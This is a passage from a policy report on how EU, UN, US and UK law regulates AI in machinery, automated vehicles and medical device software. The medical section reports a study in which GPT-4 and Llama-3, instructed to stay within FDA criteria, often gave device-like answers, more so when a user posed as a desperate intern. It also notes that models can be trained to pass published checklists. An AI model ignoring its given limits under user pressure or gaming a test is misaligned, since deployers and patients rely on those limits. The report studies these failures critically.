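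The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also incorporates earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press against or strike a person. It applies the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot, since an arm that is safe around people when it carries a sponge may not be when it carries a blade. It contains little on machine learning.

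A maker may do much the same engineering for the EU and US markets. Nearly half of the roughly 800 harmonised standards under the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive are European versions of international standards. But no US federal rule requires a declaration of conformity or a technical file for an industrial robot. In the US, the legal duty falls mainly on the warehouse or factory, which probably knows far less than the maker about how the AI might fail.

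Humanoid robots are a problem for both systems. Most machines become safer when someone cuts the power, but a robot balancing on two legs may fall on someone nearby. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright.

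Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a guide that reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published when the guide was written. Humanoids can still be sold in the EU without them, but their makers have to justify their own solutions, and a notified body must still assess any self-evolving safety system.

### The forklift maker's choices

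The forklift maker from the invented case uses a model that runs on the developer's servers. The model doesn't retrain itself in the warehouse, but the developer replaces it from time to time. The maker must first decide whether to hire a notified body for the detection system. Until the Commission's guide covers AI safety functions, hiring one is the cautious choice. If the maker checks the system without one and the authorities disagree with that decision, they can require the maker to correct the problem and, if it doesn't, restrict sales or order a recall.

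The remote connection is a harder problem because, under section 1.2.6, an interrupted network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. The truck could stop whenever the connection drops, but few warehouses would accept that, so the maker would probably need a detector on the truck itself, either a copy of the model or a simpler system.

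Running the model on the truck would also help keep the truck's records complete. The rules on software versions refer to software installed on or uploaded to the machine. If the developer changes a model on its own server, the truck's log may not record the change, even though the truck now behaves differently.

The maker could sell the same truck in the US without an outside assessment of its AI. OSHA's forklift rule applies mainly to the warehouse operator, who has to train drivers and get the maker's written approval before modifying a truck in ways that affect its safe operation.

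In the EU, a forklift maker can probably rely on a general description of the AI model's data and testing until August 2028. After that, the maker will need evidence of data quality and accuracy, and only the model developer may have much of that evidence. Forklift designs often stay on sale for years, so a truck designed in 2027 may also have to meet the later requirements, unless the delegated acts exempt existing designs.

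## Cars and self-driving systems

A forklift maker may normally check its own truck, but an EU carmaker needs type approval from a national authority. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles, and the authority, or a test laboratory it has appointed, checks them against a long list of technical regulations. Once one member state has approved a type, the maker may sell it in all of them, provided every car matches the approved design.

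Many of those regulations come from the United Nations. Countries that joined a 1958 agreement on vehicles, including the EU states, the UK and Japan, write common regulations and accept each other's approvals under them. The United States belongs only to a 1998 agreement, which produces global technical regulations that each country need not turn into national law.

### Who is driving

UN rules for AI that steers a car depend on whether a person is still driving. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed for long stretches while a human supervises. Under the regulation, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must watch both the road and the system.

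UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives instead of the person. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, a car industry information service, the system must manage every situation, including its own failures. The driver can override it at any time. The system must be able to hand control back safely and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation first limited such systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

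The same learned model could run a driver-assistance system or an automated lane-keeping system, but the safety arguments would differ. The maker of an assistance system can count on an attentive driver to catch mistakes, so safety depends heavily on whether the car detects that the driver has stopped paying attention. The maker of an automated lane-keeping system has to show that the car can drive safely on its own until someone takes over. The European Union has added Regulation 171 systems to its approval tables, so makers can get approval for an unlimited number of cars that have them.

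The main EU law for vehicles that need no driver is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, fully automated vehicles are exempt from some other approval rules only while registrations of each type stay at or below 1,500 a year across the EU. Self-parking is the first use to move beyond small numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for it, and ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes this as the step from pilots to the mass market. Driverless taxis probably still face the 1,500 cap.

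EU member states keep control of traffic law, so approval of a driverless vehicle doesn't determine where it may drive. Germany, for instance, requires separate approval of the area where the vehicle operates.

### What the maker submits

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, voted for two texts on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types. The other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries where makers certify their own cars. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out what the draft of the second text requires from a maker:

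1. A description of the conditions in which the system may drive, known as its operational design domain. It covers geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic.
2. A safety management system, meaning company procedures that cover development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits.
3. A safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
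4. Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
5. Arrangements for monitoring the cars in use and reporting safety problems, and a recorder that stores data about the automated driving.

The safety case ties the other items together. For example, a maker might claim that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus. It might argue that the car slows down whenever something hides the pavement, and give as evidence several thousand simulated variations, a few dozen track runs with a dummy, and records from road trials. An assessor can then ask whether the variations included a child, heavy rain, or a bus of an unusual shape.

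The requirements are mostly qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance threshold. Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Without a number, the maker has to propose what a competent driver would have done, and the authority has to decide whether it agrees.

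The EU's 2022 rules are similar but include an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it.

### Assessing a learned model

An approval authority judges a self-driving system by how the car behaves and how the company developed it, because it can't look through a neural network for a rule about pedestrians. The network stores what it learned as millions or billions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Some systems use one network all the way from camera image to steering command, so they don't even produce a list of detected objects to inspect.

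Collecting convincing safety statistics by driving the car is not realistic. If a fleet drives *n* hours without a death, the highest death rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Showing that a fleet meets the EU's indicative figure would therefore take 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and strictly speaking any significant change to the model would require starting again from zero.

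Simulation therefore has to supply most of the evidence, and the weakness is that it may not be realistic. If a simulator shows pedestrians at dusk more clearly than a real camera would, the model could pass every virtual test and still fail on the road. Both the EU and the UN rules require the maker to show that its simulation is credible. Makers usually do this by running the same scenario in the simulator and on a track and comparing the results. An authority can also choose its own track scenarios, which helps because the model may have trained on the maker's.

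The maker can reduce what it has to prove about the model by surrounding it with simpler software that engineers can read and test in the ordinary way, such as a separate check that brakes for any solid object ahead. But this software only helps with hazards that somebody anticipated, and a check that brakes too readily causes rear-end collisions.

All this leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), engineers and lawyers at two German universities, describe two ways to make "safe enough" more definite in approval law. One is to give makers concrete metrics and checklists, and the other is to define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. The first option has a drawback for learned models, because a maker can train a car to pass a published checklist without improving its driving elsewhere.

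Mutual recognition makes the quality of the first assessment more important. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' powers also covered countries that receive an approval from elsewhere, the UK answered that it covered only the country granting the approval. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had objected to a draft of type-approval rules because it considered an audit insufficient to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules. It wanted real driving in each country and a physical test that the car detects when it crosses a border.

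### When the UN rules take effect

The regulation on type approval, provisionally numbered 185, can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, not about a month after the June vote, as UN News expected for the rules. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and enters into force the same day. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under it.

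The first approvals may also come before the official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the forum will consider adopting its guide to both texts in March 2027.

The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into national law. China has said that its national regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions. The motoring federation FIA welcomed both texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but regards them as the start of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

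### Cars in Section B

Cars have been in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I since legislators adopted the Act in 2024. A public authority already examines cars before sale, under rules far more detailed than those for most CE-marked goods, and the legislators did not want to disturb the existing authorities and procedures. Under the Act, the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it uses the power under which it adopted its 2022 regulation on automated driving.

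The instruction has produced very little so far. The 2022 regulation predates the AI Act, and the March 2026 amendment came a few months before the instruction took effect. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, sector laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but the law sets no deadline for cars.

The practical gap may be smaller than for machinery, because the rules on automated driving already require risk management, data recording and monitoring after sale. As with machinery, the largest remaining gap is probably training data, though a good safety case would cover it.

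Article 60a covers road tests before approval, for which member states could already issue national permits. States may set up their test frameworks jointly, and the purpose of the tests must be to check whether a system meets Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. This is slightly odd for carmakers, because those articles don't yet bind them.

The European Union based the minimum conditions for these tests largely on Article 60, which governs tests of other high-risk systems. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage during the test. The legislators left out Article 60's condition that users must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, presumably because a collision cannot be reversed.

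Consent is hard to apply on a public road. The Act defines a test subject as someone who participates in the test, which fits a passenger but probably not a cyclist the car overtakes. The cyclist's protection therefore depends on the test plan and traffic law. States must help remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to public infrastructure. Vehicle law's conditions on testing still apply, except where they would prevent tests that Article 60a allows.

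### Self-certification in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can test them and order recalls afterwards. None of the standards measures how well software drives. A company that adds a self-driving system to an ordinary car, and keeps the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, therefore needs no federal approval for how the system drives.

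The standards become an obstacle once a maker removes the driver's controls, because they were written for vehicles with a human driver. In a multi-year research project, NHTSA examined how 81 of them might apply to new designs. In the meantime, a maker can request an exemption, which for commercial use allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

In April 2025 NHTSA made US-built vehicles eligible for a separate exemption programme for demonstrations, and that August it granted the first such exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Zoox now also has the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox had 105 vehicles in its demonstration fleet at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), and may now deploy up to 5,000 over the two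 years.

The exemption concerns equipment, including wipers, lamps, mirrors, brakes and glazing. But one of its conditions is that NHTSA issues operational authorisations, which it can widen as Zoox's technology matures. This gives the agency some influence over how Zoox's vehicles operate, which it lacks over a competitor whose cars still have steering wheels. Axios notes that the agency acknowledged its limited authority over automated vehicles in the same decision. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) objects that oversight designed to evolve with one company's technology could favour that company. That seems a fair worry, although a regulator with no driving standard has few alternatives to setting conditions case by case.

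NHTSA wants to make most such exemptions unnecessary. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while keeping the requirements for braking performance (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). A proposal in October covered other equipment, including cyan lights for automated vehicles (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

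The agency also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for how automated vehicles drive, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) connects the plan to incidents such as Waymo cars driving through construction zones at speed. According to the official notice on the Office of Management and Budget website, the tests are expected to be objective, practicable and repeatable.

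US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which makes the UN approach a poor fit because two competent assessors could disagree about a safety case. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that can't adopt a global regulation must notify the UN forum in writing and explain why. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the UN text into its own rules. A repeatable federal test would give makers more certainty than a safety case, but it would be much easier to train for.

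States control who may drive on their roads. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and a second state agency licenses paid rides. Some places have not opened their roads to driverless services. In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow them stalled in committee in November 2026 amid concern about jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace much of this variation with a federal framework.

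### The UK's responsible company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a step after type approval. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The government must set out safety principles for that decision, and these must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

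Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This can be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to do the job. Its main duty is to ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the self-driving test for as long as it is authorised, so its responsibility continues after the sale. The authorities can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if the case involves a death or serious injury.

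While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for careless driving because of what the car does. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car signals, after a set warning period, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody in the vehicle has this role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

Most of this still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, and companies could run small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority.

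EU type approval also has a responsible company, the manufacturer that holds the approval, but its responsibility is to make sure its cars match the approved type. Each member state decides whether anyone counts as the driver when an automated car runs a red light.

### The voice assistant

Type approval covers little of what a car's voice assistant does. UN cybersecurity rules cover the car's software in general, and new EU cars must have a system that warns distracted drivers, but no approval authority checks whether the assistant's answers are correct.

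For now, a car's built-in assistant has to meet more of the AI Act's rules than the system that steers the car. An assistant that only finds radio stations and answers questions is probably not high-risk, and the exemption for Section B covers only high-risk systems. The rest of the Act therefore applies to the assistant as it would to a chatbot on a website, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

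If the driver can also ask the assistant to change lanes, it is probably high-risk, and most of the AI Act then no longer applies to it.

### The carmaker's choices

The carmaker from the invented case can add a voice assistant with little regulatory difficulty, as long as the assistant can't control the steering or brakes. Using the same general-purpose model to help drive the car would face much more.

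A carmaker that wants to use a developer's AI model in cars for the EU market has to choose between driver assistance and automation. Assistance, under UN Regulation 171, is the easier start because the driver remains the backup. The model would have to run in the vehicle, since a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in a second. The carmaker also needs the developer to keep that version of the model unchanged. It can test the car's behaviour itself, but an assessor may also ask what data the model was trained on, and the developer may not want to answer.

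In the US, the carmaker could certify and sell the same car without prior federal review of the model, if the car met the equipment standards. It would need state permission only for the car to drive without a human driver.

In the UK, a self-driving car needs an authorised entity, but an assistance system does not. The carmaker and the developer would have to agree which of them takes on that role. The developer controls the model, but a firm that sells one model to thousands of customers has little reason to accept responsibility for how one of them uses it. If the developer refuses, the carmaker has to convince the government that it can keep the car safe with a model it did not train and cannot fully inspect.

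## Medical devices and diagnostic software

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker states for it, whereas vehicle law applies to a car whatever its maker says about it.

### The maker's stated purpose

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation took effect in May 2021, and its In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation, which covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue, followed a year later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend both, describes a device as any instrument, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease.

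The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2012, when it held that equipment for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. In 2017 it held that software for checking a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device, even though it never acts on the patient's body.

Authorities judge the maker's intention from its documents, including the label, the instructions, the advertising and the maker's evaluation of its clinical evidence. The law does not cover general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it. For example, a spreadsheet does not become a medical device when a doctor uses it to calculate doses. Software for lifestyle and wellbeing is also outside the law.

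General chatbots fit this test badly. A symptom checker and a chatbot might give the same answer to a person describing chest pain, but the symptom checker is a device because its maker sells it for assessing symptoms, while the chatbot probably isn't because its developer sells it as a general assistant. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it stated that the service, which can draw on a user's medical records, was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer helps a developer, but it would help little if the advertising promised a diagnosis.

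The stated-purpose test keeps spreadsheets and search engines out of a system built for scanners and pacemakers, and it lets makers know in advance whether their products are covered. Its weakness is that people's actual use of a product has very little effect on whether it is regulated as a medical device. Under the Machinery Regulation, a forklift maker has to consider foreseeable misuse, but only because the truck is already a machine. Foreseeable medical use alone does not make a chatbot a medical device. Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) that developers should need approval for chatbots that give medical advice, but regulators have mostly continued to rely on stated purpose.

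### How the EU classes software

The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

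Read literally, Rule 11 would put a lot of software in class III, because almost any missed diagnosis can kill somebody. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities advise on the rules, has published guidance that also considers how directly the software influences the decision:

| What the software's output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
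|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The device's class therefore depends largely on how the maker words its claim. Software that "diagnoses" stroke from a scan belongs in class III, while software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a doctor's list might be in class IIb, even if both run the same model.

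Software that reads tissue slides or laboratory results usually falls under the in vitro diagnostics regulation, which has its own classes, A to D.

Makers of ordinary class I software check their own products. Makers of software in class IIa or above need a notified body to examine their quality system and at least a sample of their technical files. According to the Commission's proposal, EU states had designated 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for in vitro diagnostics by December 2025.

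Device makers also have to carry out a clinical evaluation, which has no equivalent in machinery or vehicle law. They must show with clinical data that the device benefits patients as claimed and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Software that finds nodules accurately in stored images does not meet this requirement if nobody knows whether doctors would act on its findings.

### The AI Act on top of device law

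The EU's regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics are both listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to AI devices that need an outside assessor. These are devices above class I or class A, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says the vast majority of AI devices are in these higher classes, and only a narrow category that makers can certify themselves may fall outside the requirements.

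The July 2026 amendments on convenience features help device makers only slightly. They could exclude an AI system that only schedules a scanner's maintenance, but not software that reads scans, because that software is itself a product rather than a component.

A maker goes through a single assessment, by one notified body, under both the device regulations and the AI Act. The device regulations already require risk management, a technical file and monitoring after sale, so the AI Act will mainly add rules on training data, logs, declared accuracy and human oversight. The hospital will also have duties as a deployer, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the system. The Act has no counterpart to the device regulations' clinical evaluation, so a system could meet all of the Act's technical requirements without anyone showing that patients do better.

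Taylor Wessing advises makers to build the new requirements into their existing quality system and device files. That work may be unnecessary if legislators first move devices out of Section A.

### The attempt to move devices to Section B

The Commission published two overlapping proposals within a month. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 left devices in Section A and mainly offered more time to comply. The proposal of 16 December, procedure 2025/0404(COD), would move both device regulations to Section B. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Commission's digital policy department led the first proposal and its health department led the second.

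Under the December proposal, the AI Act would apply to devices only through the few provisions that cover all Section B products. According to the recital on AI, the Commission may set AI requirements "where needed", taking the Act's technical requirements into account (reproduced in amendments by CPME, the committee representing European doctors, 2026). This is much weaker than the instruction for machinery, which obliges the Commission to act. If the Commission never found new rules necessary, device makers would never have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements.

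Other parts of the proposal would reduce checks on AI devices further:

- Some software would move to a lower risk class. Software that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if devices stayed in Section A.
- For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would examine the technical file of one representative device, which could stand for the maker's entire portfolio.
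- Clinical data could include published studies that have not necessarily gone through peer review, and more makers could rely on non-clinical data alone.
- A maker and its notified body could agree a predetermined change control plan, which lists later changes in advance.

The Commission expects the whole reform to save EUR 3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment and saw no viable alternatives to these measures.

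Parliament tried to make the transfer sooner through the Omnibus. The Portuguese institute IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* explains that on 26 March 2026 Parliament adopted an amendment deleting Section A and moving all its laws to Section B. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, presents the AI safeguards as intact, with device assessors checking them. *Medical AI at risk*, by the campaign group Health Action International, objected to the plan beforehand because devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations. The campaign group's description fits Section B better, since the AI requirements do not apply there directly.

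The Council wanted both sets of requirements to continue in parallel. The compromise of 7 May moved only machinery, which MedTech Europe attributes to the Council's position. Parliament then approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

That settled the Omnibus but not the December proposal, which is still going through the legislature separately. National governments may also be more open to the idea in those negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several delegations supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Some wanted to add to the Commission's powers to set AI requirements, a change that would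 address the proposal's weakest point. Several were also cautious about the cumulative effect of the simplifications.

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Its revisions largely keep the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The transfer to Section B seems to have survived, since TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act, while the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed improvements in how the two laws fit together in *MDR-Reform*.

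None of this is law yet. As of June, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, and the Council had not yet agreed its own. The two must then negotiate a common text. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) raised the possibility of talks starting at the end of the year, which now looks hard to achieve. For now, devices remain in Section A, and makers have to prepare for requirements that take effect in August 2028 but that legislators may well remove before then.

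### Three routes to the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from intended use, but it reviews many devices itself instead of relying on notified bodies. Apart from low-risk devices that are exempt from review, a maker has three main routes:

1. In a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
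2. De Novo classification is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA grants it, later makers can use the device as their own predicate.
3. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The maker has to provide valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials.

More than nine in ten authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route. It is relatively quick, but regulators using it assess a device mainly by comparing it with an earlier product. That product may come from another firm, which had compared it with a still earlier one, so the clinical evidence behind the chain may be old or thin.

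The De Novo route can produce stronger evidence. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of patients without the disease.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had about 1,250 entries in July 2025, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, and the agency has added more since. The list is incomplete because it depends largely on how makers describe their products in public summaries.

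### Decision support, wellness and generative AI

Congress removed some software from the FDA's control in 2016. Decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it displays or analyses medical information, it supports a health professional's decision, and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is also not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

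In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on both exemptions. Its earlier policy generally required decision-support software to offer a professional several options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The new wellness guidance also allows some wearables to estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the maker sells them only for wellness.

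The decision-support exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot for the public. It also fits awkwardly with large language models in hospitals, because a doctor can check the sources a model cites but can't see how it reached its answer. A chatbot developer that stays outside FDA review therefore does so mainly by not claiming a medical use, much as it would in the EU.

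A device that uses generative AI may also give answers its maker never tested. The FDA's digital health advisers discussed this problem on 6 November 2025, using the hypothetical case of a prescription chatbot that treats depression. They then considered versions that were available without a prescription, could diagnose, or treated children. Their concerns included invented answers, missed signs of suicidal thinking, and how the chatbot would hand a patient over to a human. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

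The FDA's main steps in the following weeks applied to digital products generally. In December 2025 it announced a pilot in which makers of certain devices for chronic conditions, including mental health conditions, can ask it not to enforce some requirements while they collect data on real patients. It issued the relaxed guidance a month later. Neither step set a standard for testing an open-ended therapy chatbot.

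A company can avoid medical device regulation by marketing its chatbot as a wellness product. A company that wants to claim a treatment effect has to pay for trials and then compete with general assistants that made no such claim. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that used scripted answers, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of FDA authorisation.

### Testing chatbots against the device criteria

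In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would stay within the FDA's exemption for decision support. They gave the models instructions based on the agency's criteria, then asked them about preventive care and medical emergencies.

On preventive care, the final answers from both models met the criteria for software that isn't a device. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, for example because they gave a specific instruction for an urgent situation. When the researchers had the user pose as a desperate intern, the share of device-like responses on preventive care rose from zero to 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama-3. In emergencies, the share was 68% for GPT-4 and 76% for Llama-3.

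Both models are now old, and device-like output does not make a model a device under US law. The study still matters for regulation because it undermines one obvious solution, instructing a general model not to produce device-like output. The models were given the criteria and often went beyond them anyway.

Developers also seem to have relied less on warnings over time. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, tested successive generations of models with medical questions and images. About 26% of answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with under 1% in 2025.

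A capable model does not necessarily help the people who consult it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or their usual sources, such as a search engine, on ten written medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models named one in under 35% of cases, and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do next. Some gave the model incomplete information, and others overlooked good suggestions when the model offered several. The participants were not ill, which may have affected how carefully they asked. But the result is a good argument for device regulators' practice of testing a product with its intended users rather than testing only the software.

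### Clinical evidence for authorised devices

Authorisation does not guarantee a clinical trial. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, looked for clinical validation data on 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found none published for 226 (43%), and only 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial.

A later review by Windecker and colleagues, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), covered 903 devices. The public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of them, and for 24% they stated that the maker had done none. Only 8% of the reported studies were prospective, meaning researchers followed new patients instead of reusing old records, and 2.4% were randomised. Fewer than a third gave results by sex. These figures cover only the public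 summaries, and some makers may have given the FDA evidence that the summaries leave out.

The evidence for products sold in the EU was no better at first. In 2021 van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 AI radiology products with a CE mark. A follow-up in 2025 found such evidence for about two thirds of 173 products, up from about a third. Many of the 100 products in the first study came to market under the looser directives that the 2017 regulations replaced, which may explain part of the improvement.

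Sweden's MASAI trial shows that large trials are possible. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI system. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common than in the control group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. A retrospective test on stored images could not have shown this, but few manufacturers have a national screening programme in which to run such a trial.

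### One X-ray, two products

In the hypothetical case, the device maker and the software firm build on the same general-purpose model. Each product receives the same chest X-ray and is asked whether it shows anything worrying.

The device maker sells its software to help doctors find signs of disease, so the software is a medical device in both the EU and the US. In the EU it would probably fall into class IIb or III, because a missed tumour or collapsed lung can kill. The maker needs a notified body and a clinical evaluation of the version it sells, and from August 2028 it must meet the AI Act's requirements if devices are still in Section A. In the US, the software does not qualify for the decision-support exemption because it analyses an image. Earlier chest X-ray software could serve as a predicate for a 510(k), but the FDA might decide that a model able to answer any question raises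 different safety questions from one that marks nodules. The maker would then need the De Novo route. Limiting the output to a fixed list of findings would make both the EU and US reviews easier. In either market, the maker depends on the model developer for some of the evidence.

The software firm's assistant answers visitors' questions on websites such as a furniture retailer's. If a visitor uploads an X-ray and the assistant describes a possible tumour, medical device law doesn't apply, because nobody offered the assistant for that purpose. The firm's main duty under the AI Act is to make sure visitors know they are dealing with AI. If the firm sold the same assistant to a private clinic that invited patients to upload scans for an opinion, the assistant would be a medical device, and the firm would probably need the same kinds of evidence as the device maker.

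The firm could instruct the furniture assistant to refuse medical questions. It would need to check that the assistant still refuses when a worried visitor insists, given how GPT-4 and Llama-3 behaved in the tests by Weissman and colleagues, but device law gives the firm no reason to check.

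## Standalone applications and models sold through an API

The AI Act contains the EU's main safety rules for software that no product law covers, and it sets separate duties for applications and for the models behind them.

### High-risk uses in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas in which an application can be high-risk without being part of a product. RTR, the Austrian telecoms regulator, lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. For example, the list covers software that filters job applications or scores individuals' credit, but not software that detects fraud or only drafts job adverts.

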